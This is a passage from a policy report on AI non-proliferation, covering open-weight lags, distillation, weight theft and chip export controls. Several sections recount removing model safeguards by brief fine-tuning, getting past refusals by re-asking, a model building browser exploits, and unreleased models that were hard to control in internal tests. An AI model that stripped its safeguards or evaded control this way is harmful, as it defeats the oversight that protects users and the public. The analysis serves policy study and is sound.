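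The data end in August 2025, and the lag may have changed since. In a 2026 talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that within about 18 months a single RTX 5090 gaming card would run a model as capable as GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model. Open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones in 2026, so if he is right, gaming cards would be well over a year behind the frontier. This is weak evidence that the lag has grown, because it is one speaker's guess and he called it conservative.

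The lag also depends on developers publishing the models that people run at home. If every capable developer stopped publishing, better gaming cards alone would not give anyone a better model to run.

### The falling price of a given score

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. Over three years, that cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year for the games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. In January 2025, reaching 75% on GPQA Diamond with a model from OpenAI's o3 series cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

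The cost of an ability falls fastest when the ability is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for something nobody else offers, until competition and better technology bring the price down. They also warn that their figures are not exact and that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

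In an earlier paper, *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave a lower estimate, finding that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They attribute the decline to competition, cheaper hardware and better algorithms, with algorithms accounting for about a 3-fold improvement each year.

An outsider running a stolen copy doesn't benefit from all of these causes. Competition between American developers lowers the price of their services, but it doesn't help somebody who has to buy a server. A stolen model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits will still take up 500 GB next year, and users can compress it only so far before the quality suffers. Much of the decline comes from developers replacing one model with another that does the same work with less computation. Outsiders benefit from that only if they also get the newer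 model or the method behind it. For somebody cut off from the developers' services, the 3-fold figure plus whatever they gain from newer chips is probably a better guide than the 13-fold one.

Training a model of a given ability also takes less computation each year. Epoch AI estimates that the requirement falls about sixfold annually, much faster than the halving every 8.4 months that Kembery cited. If the sixfold rate held for the trillion-parameter example, a developer could match the model a year later with one week on the same 2,000 chips. Even if a club guarded its weights perfectly, outsiders with a few hundred chips might eventually train a comparable model.

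### Ten thousand copies

The arithmetic so far has mostly covered one copy with one user, but some of the most impressive AI results of 2026 took a great many copies. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, which is about 880,000 agent-hours. An outsider with the same model who could run only 50 agents would need about two years, if the work divided perfectly.

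Fifty agents probably wouldn't need the same total hours as ten thousand. They might need fewer, since ten thousand agents may duplicate a lot of each other's work. But they might need more if the search succeeded only because so many agents tried different ideas at once, with the few promising ones guiding the rest.

Waiting would also help the outsider. If costs fell 13-fold in a year, the budget for 50 agents would pay for 650, which would finish in under two months. An outsider who waited a year would then finish ten months before one who started at once. Even with a 3-fold fall, waiting would save about four months. The need for many copies therefore delays outsiders too, but the delay for any given task gets shorter every year.

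Another option is to rent the chips. If an eight-chip server can run 50 agents, which is only a guess, 10,000 agents would need 200 servers, or 1,600 chips, nearly as many as the cluster that trained the model in the example. At $3 an hour for each chip, 88 hours would cost about $420,000. OpenAI's agents may well have used a much larger model, so the real bill could be several times higher, but plenty of organisations could still pay it. It would be harder to find a cloud company willing to rent out 1,600 chips at short notice without asking what they were for.

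The Navier–Stokes result is an extreme case of inference scaling, in which a model gets better results by doing more computation when somebody uses it. For example, it may write out a longer chain of reasoning, or make many attempts and keep the best. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this changes the economics of AI. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises his argument that a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all users, but every use of the model costs money. If harder problems take more reasoning, solving them will remain expensive. Epoch AI accepts this argument but rejects the assumption that inference will stay so expensive.

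By Epoch AI's own count, the average output length of reasoning models was growing 5-fold a year in 2025, compared with 2.2-fold for other models, which fits Ord's view that the hardest problems take ever more computation. But the price data already include the cost of longer answers, because they measure the cost of reaching a given score by any means, and that cost has fallen very quickly. Ord seems right about the newest abilities, and Epoch AI about those that are a year or two old. This is close to Toner's distinction between the frontier and a fixed capability. The more computation a frontier system needs when it is used, the less a thief gains from the weights alone.

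### Who has the chips to run many copies?

The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Li estimates this capacity by combining chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs AI models. A government that counted only operations per second would therefore underestimate how many copies a given stock of chips could run.

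Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents the coming supply of chips could support. They start from projected shipments, from 2025 through 2027, of high-bandwidth memory, which limits how many AI chips the industry can make. Running day and night, agents based on the most capable models could work as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If those employees work 40 hours a week, this equals about 33 million to 170 million agents running at once. Chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, could support about 1.9 billion agents. The estimate covers the hours worked, not the quality of the work, and some of the chips could enter service later if data centre construction is delayed.

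Ten thousand agents is only about one in 3,300 of the lower estimate, so an outsider would need only a small share of the world's chips to repeat something like the Navier–Stokes run. Competing with the club's members across science, industry and the military would take a much larger share, and the distribution of chips favours the club. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries.

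But a country can have most of the chips inside its borders without controlling who uses them. Epoch AI notes that the top AI developers don't use much of the world's AI compute, although OpenAI and Anthropic may use more of it in the next few years. Other companies have the rest, and many of them rent it out. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage would make access to frontier capabilities more expensive and move everyday users to smaller models. A shortage would also make it harder for outsiders to rent thousands of chips, but it would do little to stop someone who needed only eight.

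### Which dangers need only one copy?

Even a long series of conversations with a novice who wants help making a pathogen comes to perhaps a million tokens, which one server could produce in hours or days. If the model is good enough to get the novice past the difficult steps, running ten thousand more copies adds almost nothing, because the remaining work is in the laboratory.

Some cyberattacks are nearly as cheap. Bogaart and colleagues report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Software makers often publish a fix before all their users have received it. The model used these fixes to identify the underlying flaws, then built working attacks against browsers that hadn't been updated. Firefox has more than 200 million users, and once an attack exists, criminals can reuse it without running the model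 again.

If a model helps someone make a contagious pathogen or attack software, the result can spread without the model. The pathogen multiplies in its victims, and anybody can copy the software. One machine running the model can therefore be enough to cause harm on a very large scale.

Other dangers depend on how much work the AI does. A government that wanted to read and assess everything its citizens write would need enormous numbers of tokens every day. So would a criminal group that wanted agents to break into thousands of organisations at once, with each attack adapted to its target. The same is true of large research programmes, such as developing new weapons or the next AI model, and of replacing a large part of a country's workforce. All of these activities need many chips for a long time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024)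 points out that using AI on a large scale can require a data centre as conspicuous as one used for training, so a government has a fair chance of noticing it.

One limit of governing AI through hardware, according to the same paper, is that some specialised models are dangerous despite needing little compute. The paper recommends exempting small-scale computing from such controls, partly to protect privacy. This seems sensible, since the alternative would be to monitor everybody's computers, but it means that hardware controls would largely miss dangers that need only one copy of a model.

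The boundary between the two groups also changes. Ten thousand agents might spend a week finding a new way to break into a common operating system, and anyone with the resulting program could then use that method.

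## How do capabilities leave the leading developers, and how fast?

Outsiders can run a dangerous model privately if the developer publishes its weights or someone steals them. They can also build a model of similar ability, with or without training it on a better model's answers. Many people don't need the weights, because they can pay to use the model over the internet. These routes differ in what outsiders get and in who could have stopped them from getting it.

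### Published weights

Downloading a published model does not give someone the means to make the next one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the recipe for the training data. But a downloaded model is easy to alter. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which a few dozen training examples and a few minutes were enough to remove a model's safeguards.

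Only the developer, or a government with power over it, can prevent capabilities from spreading through an open-weight release, and only before the release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer cannot monitor users, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model afterwards. The safeguards built into open models have also been weak. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro's hacking skills, the model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again a few times. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

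Mozilla reports that politicians in Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would have missed most of the strongest open models anyway, because Chinese companies publish them. Some American firms would also object to losing these models, because prominent US developers now build products on them (Hsiao, 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*). A club that included China could do more, but only if Beijing stopped Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai from publishing. The countries outside the club would lose most. Gomes notes that only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with the graphics processors that AI needs, and sees open-weight models as one of the few ways for other countries to have AI they control.

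### How far behind are the published models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

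This figure depends on when it is measured. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, when it was 64 days behind. The other 29 days passed after that without a better open model. The lag for outsiders is therefore shortest on release day and grows until the next release.

The lag in hacking ability is longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, place Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The leading closed models had reached 171. They add that some of the scores come from only a few tests. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months. The two estimates are closer than they look, because AISI counted from one model's release to the other's,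 whereas Epoch AI counted back from October.

AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released during most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But it warned that this did not show whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. In October, GLM-5.3 still scored slightly below both on Epoch AI's index.

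Other measures of the lag give different results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average overall lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models can finish. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, separated tests with public questions from tests with secret ones.

| Measure | Estimate by | Lag of the best open-weight models |
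|---|---|---|
| Overall score, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| Overall score, average for early 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of task | Mozilla | about 4.4 months |
| Separate hacking skills | AISI | 4 months |
| Simulated attack on a whole network | AISI | just under 7 months |
| Cybersecurity index | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | Epoch AI | about 7 months |
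| Nine public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |

The last two rows suggest one reason for the spread. Developers can tune a model for a public test, either deliberately or because its questions ended up in the training data. If the secret tests are fairer, the public tests make open models look about four months closer than they are.

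Open models also seem to do better on short tasks than on long ones. AISI's simulated network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. It treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

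The choice of tests matters for trends too. Once open and closed models all score near the maximum on an old test, the gap on that test disappears even if their abilities still differ greatly. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore compares models in each era on the benchmarks people cared about at the time. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, shows that a single index can mislead. A straight line through the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis's main index reached zero on that date. Dborin didn't believe the forecast, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On that date, Raschka's measure still showed a gap of 93 days.

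Benchmarks miss much of what makes a model useful. Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as analysing data and designing graphics. None of the models met its standards reliably, but the open-weight ones struggled even with the well-defined tasks that the best closed models handled fairly well. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

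Other omissions make open models look weaker than they would be when used by an attacker. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of them, but a serious attacker would. Open models are also much cheaper to run. One run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with the stronger. None of these lags measures how far repeated attempts can make up for lower ability.

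The lag in the most dangerous skills is probably closer to half a year than to three months. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) compared this estimate with Moonshot's release of a very strong new model ten weeks later, but Epoch AI's October figure is still at the lower end of Amodei's range.

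### Paid and resold access

Paying customers can use a new model on the day the company releases it, but they don't get a copy of it, and the company can close their accounts.

Providers do not always know who their customers are. American AI companies exclude users in China, but Lawfare describes a supply chain of intermediaries who sell access there anyway. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's servers. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues used this service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, with ten examples and for less than $0.20. A provider can check the training examples that customers send it, but not those they use to fine-tune a model they have downloaded.

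Providers have more control over API access than over any other route by which capabilities leave them, which is why Emery-Xu and colleagues want the club to compensate outsiders with API access. But customers can use a model's answers to train their own models.

### Distillation

In distillation, developers train a weaker "student" model on answers from a stronger "teacher" model. They see only the teacher's answers, never its weights, and they still need a model to train, chips to train it on, and some skill in choosing the examples.

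AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents. It includes an example of distillation, in which developers train one model on another's answers. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to improve an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. A former Alibaba engineer said the method is attractive because a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can then train on it repeatedly. According to the review, distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model but cannot reproduce everything the original model can do.

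On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory covers activity since late 2024 and specifies which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' conclusion that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and reports that the companies used billions of tokens from millions of exchanges.

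At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard way of developing AI, according to an American official whom Reuters interviewed. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. They are largely right that distillation is standard. It is not illegal, and developers elsewhere use it too. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models, but they do so through terms of service, and a Chinese company that ignores those terms has not necessarily committed a crime.

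It is harder to say how much of China's progress distillation explains. The same American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as calling theft by distillation "part of the reason" for the rapid progress.

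Reuters' documents show that distillation is common, but neither they nor the number of tokens shows how much it adds. Fifty billion tokens is only a third of one per cent of the 15 trillion a developer might use to train a large model from scratch, so distillation can hardly replace the first and most expensive stage of training. But a small set of well-chosen answers can make a large difference in the later stages, where a model learns to reason and carry out tasks.

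Amazon has far better access to chips than Moonshot, yet its open model is about three months further behind. This could be because Moonshot learns from American models, as the advisory alleges, while Amazon keeps to its competitors' terms, or because Moonshot has better researchers. Separating the two explanations would require training the same Chinese model with and without the American models' answers, which only the Chinese companies are in a position to do.

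Model providers can try to stop distillation by looking for suspicious patterns of use, but a question that helps to train a rival may look exactly like one from an ordinary customer. The advisory says that the companies also bought access through cloud services, resellers and a grey market, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). In April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Shanghai researchers had a similar worry about becoming dependent on other people's breakthroughs. But a student model keeps what it has already learned when its makers lose access to the teacher, so better detection would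 mainly slow down the next student.

### Rediscovery

Other developers can also reach the same capabilities by working out the methods themselves or reading about them. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI's core techniques are well known and that adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced models within months. They conclude that any non-proliferation regime for AI would constantly erode.

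Reasoning models are a good example of how quickly a capability can spread. OpenAI released the first of its o1 models in September 2024. It did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. DeepSeek's R1 reached a similar level in January 2025, 130 days later by Raschka's count. DeepSeek published the weights and described its method, so other developers no longer had to find one themselves.

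R1 may not have been an independent discovery. Just Security reports that Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, and that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser when R1 came out, spoke of "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek may well have both distilled those models and made discoveries of its own. OpenAI had also helped its rivals by releasing o1, which showed them that the approach worked and was worth spending money on.

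Someone who rediscovers a method doesn't get the model's weights and still needs engineers, data and enough chips for a full training run, so a club could slow this route by withholding chips. It would have to restrict what researchers publish, and perhaps where they work, to withhold the ideas too. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of non-proliferation whether they would accept such restrictions. They also warn that a single breakthrough that made training much cheaper could destabilise a regime that relied on denial alone. Leaked methods add to this risk, because a departing employee can explain an important idea in a few sentences.

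### Theft

A thief who copies the weights of a closed model gets its full capabilities without the provider's monitoring. The thief needs hardware to run the model, and may have to write some software, but doesn't have to train it. Theft is also the only way for an outsider to get a copy of a model that its developer never meant to release.

A developer cannot undo the theft of a model's weights. When uranium is stolen, its owner can notice that it is missing, and the police can recover it. Someone who steals weights takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and finding one copy doesn't remove the others. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA models. About a week later somebody posted them online, and from then on anyone could download them. AISI's reasons for calling a release irreversible apply equally to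 a leak.

Theft by a government may have more limited effects, because a government that steals a frontier model has good reasons to keep it from everyone else, including criminals in its own country. A club might then face one new rival instead of thousands of new users, but only as long as that government guards the model better than the developer did.

Large model files take longer to steal over a network, which helps defenders somewhat. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, so copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take three and a half hours. If the developer limited all outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to ten megabits per second, copying would take more than two weeks, giving the developer more time to notice. This limit would not stop an employee who can carry the weights out on a disk.

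It is difficult for outsiders to judge how well the leading developers protect their weights, partly because a detailed description would help thieves. In 2024, the American research institute RAND proposed five levels of security for model weights, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. The scale describes what good protection would require, but a government in late 2026 cannot use it to find out which developers have achieved it. Known cases of espionage are only indirect evidence. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios. Trade secrets are different from a finished model, but the case shows that an insider is a realistic threat. Members of a club that relies on secrecy would need a way to check each other's security, since a theft from the most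 careless member could end that secrecy for all of them.

### Models that nobody outside can use

The lags above are between open models and publicly available closed ones. Raschka notes that the developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely, and some staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

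If this is right, the real gap is larger than the public one. Suppose a company has had a model for six months without releasing it. An open model three months behind the best public model is then about nine months behind the best one in existence. Holding models back can even shrink the measured gap, because open models keep improving while the best public model stays the same. There is no matching information on what the Chinese companies have not released, so the gap between the two countries' best private models could be larger or smaller than this.

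Keeping a model internal also prevents outsiders from downloading it, buying access to it or training on its answers, which leaves theft and rediscovery as the remaining routes. In this way the two companies are already practising a kind of non-proliferation without a treaty. However, it depends on decisions they can reverse and on no competitor publishing something as good. Some of the insiders Axios describes think the safety problems are fixable, in which case the companies may release the models after all. Anthropic itself said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

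This kind of secrecy would also weaken an NPT-style club's bargain with other countries. If the members considered their best models too dangerous for anyone else to use, they could offer outsiders only older ones as compensation, and those countries would have more reason to build or steal their own.

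## What have chip export controls kept from spreading?

A country that decides to build its own models needs chips, and since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best ones out of China. These export controls are the closest thing so far to a test of AI non-proliferation. They differ from NPT+ in that their main target, China, is a prospective member of the club and receives no compensation. They also focus on hardware and leave model weights mostly unrestricted. Still, they provide four years of evidence about what happens when a few governments withhold an essential input.

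### How the controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence mainly by how fast they calculate. Its measure, "total processing performance", is the trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The usual threshold has been 4,800 since October 2023. A second measure divides the score by the chip's silicon area, to catch small chips that a buyer could combine.

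Licences for American exporters alone would achieve little, because most of the factories are in Taiwan. BIS therefore also claims authority over many foreign-made chips. Under its foreign direct product rules, American export law can cover a chip made abroad if its makers used certain American technology, software or machines, as nearly every advanced factory does. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended this authority to more foreign chip-making equipment.

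Export controls on chips work only if factories know whose chips they are making. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, unknowingly made processors for Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, which ordered them through intermediaries. In 2025 Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that TSMC had made more than two million. Factories must now presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless its designer has approval or the factory can show that it is not one. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways a factory can show this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

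The Dutch government has also not let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet chipmaking machines to China. These machines use light of a much shorter wavelength than the older deep ultraviolet ones, so they can print finer patterns in a single exposure. Chinese factories instead use the older machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that produced the necessary light but had not yet made a working chip.

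The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections, and a year later BIS dropped the connection test and restricted those too. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have extended licensing worldwide and controlled the weights of some advanced closed models. After industry and allies protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, an H100 with more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms a month later. Exporters must certify, among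 other things, that the US has enough supply and that the Chinese recipient has adequate security (Federal Register, 2026).

The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* reads the H200 decision as a sign of a "moving gap" policy, in which Washington concentrates on staying ahead and no longer considers it essential to slow its competitors. This is almost exactly Toner's frontier target. A government with this aim can sell last year's chips to help pay for next year's, but it has given up on keeping any fixed capability from its rival.

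Policy tightened again on 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect. Exporters now need licences to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, as well as to China and many other countries. BIS added the five because it sees a risk that buyers there will pass chips on. American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also covers data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

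### What China has gone without

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but it is held back because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and Huawei's best chips do less work for the same energy.

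Comparing single sites exaggerates the gap a little, since China could spread its chips over more places. Bogaart and colleagues give national shares that put China at roughly a seventh of the American total, which is still a very large difference between the two leading AI powers.

The controls probably explain much of this gap, but it is harder to say exactly how much, because nobody can observe how China would have developed without them. Huawei's production problems follow quite directly from the restrictions on lithography and memory, and Chinese companies bought Nvidia's chips in large numbers when they were allowed to. But in 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia was permitted to sell them, partly to create demand for Chinese chips. American companies have also spent more on data centres than anyone else.

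The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to foreign data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). This is a forecast, and people close to Moonshot may have reasons to make the restrictions sound damaging. If it is right, users of Moonshot's models would fall considerably further behind the frontier between releases. If each major model started two months behind and Moonshot replaced it after six months, users would be eight months behind just before the next release. With a year between releases, they would be 14 months behind, unless another developer filled the gap.

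Chip controls can slow proliferation even among people who never try to buy a restricted chip. Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open models, so if the controls slow those developers, criminals in any country have to wait longer for the models.

Chinese chips are already replacing American ones for some purposes. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This work, called inference, can be split among separate machines that each run a copy of the finished model, so a company can mostly make up for slower chips and connections by buying more chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, and one failure can hold up the rest. DeepSeek's experience therefore doesn't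 show that Huawei's chips could train DeepSeek's next large model, but it suggests that the controls will stop limiting mass use of AI before they stop limiting training.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

In 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a column in Pakistan's Express Tribune, Mahmood (2026) claims that China produces only about 4% as much AI compute as the United States and gets most of what it has from smuggled or rented American chips. The column gives no source for either claim, and the second may well be overstated, because Nvidia legally sold China many slowed-down chips before 2025. If the column is even roughly right, the controls have been much better at limiting Chinese chip production than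 at keeping American chips from Chinese users.

Enforcement also can't easily recover smuggled chips that have already reached Chinese data centres. These chips keep working for years, so they could still be used even if a government stopped all smuggling tomorrow.

A Chinese company that could not import an H100 used to be able to rent time on one in Malaysia, which was simpler than smuggling because no chip crossed the Chinese border. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to prevent companies from using such remote access to get around the restrictions on shipping. Anyone who exports, resells or transfers chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

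"Significant" means a combined processing score above 12 million, the equivalent of about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. That is far too few to train a frontier model, which is presumably the intention. But a company with 760 H100s could still train the trillion-parameter example in about three and a half months. Alternatively, it could run 4,750 agents, on the earlier guess that one server can run 50.

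Morrison Foerster notes that data centres count together if their operators network them to share resources and balance work as a unified whole, so a company can't avoid the rule by spreading one training run over several linked sites. But it seems that a company could rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites and run separate copies of a finished model on all 7,000.

Enforcement also depends heavily on what sellers know. The rule covers a later change of use, even when the current owner of the chips had no part in the original sale, but somebody still has to find out that the customer behind a cloud account has a Chinese parent company. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about enforcement capacity and the choice of countries. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold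 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". As of early December 2026, it is too soon to look for an effect.

### Withdrawing a model

The Commerce Department has also used export controls to restrict AI models. On 12 June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June had called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October 2026, concludes that these measures amount to a licensing system in practice.

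This is a more direct precedent than chip licences for a club that wants to deny outsiders dangerous models. It needed no inspectors and no agreement with other governments. It was possible because Anthropic kept the weights on servers it controlled. Even an order from Beijing to withdraw Kimi K3 would not have removed the copies people had already downloaded. Anthropic also could not take back any answers that customers had saved to train their own models.

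The episode also shows a weakness in the proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues to compensate outsiders partly with API access. A single government interrupted access to an American company's best models for 19 days. A country whose hospitals or army depended on those models would have wanted its own before access returned.

In the November rule, BIS deleted the export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created and the Trump administration had never enforced. American officials now have detailed rules for chips and seem prepared to deal with models company by company.

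### Ten signatures in San Francisco

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, a pact on protecting AI supply chains. The partners are Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026) attributes the list of signatories to the State Department's release, and *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) gives the same list.

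Other counts have simple explanations. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) followed the Financial Times in counting nine governments. The newspaper's list of partners, as repeated by the Thai news site RYT9, omits Singapore. Larger numbers refer to other documents from Pax Silica, the American-led initiative behind the declaration. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, reports that by August 25 parties had signed the original Pax Silica Declaration and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on the opportunities of AI.

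The Chinese news site Guancha reported in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the new declaration within days. On 25 November, however, the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily still put the number of partners at nine in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). It objects that the partners are building "an exclusive small circle".

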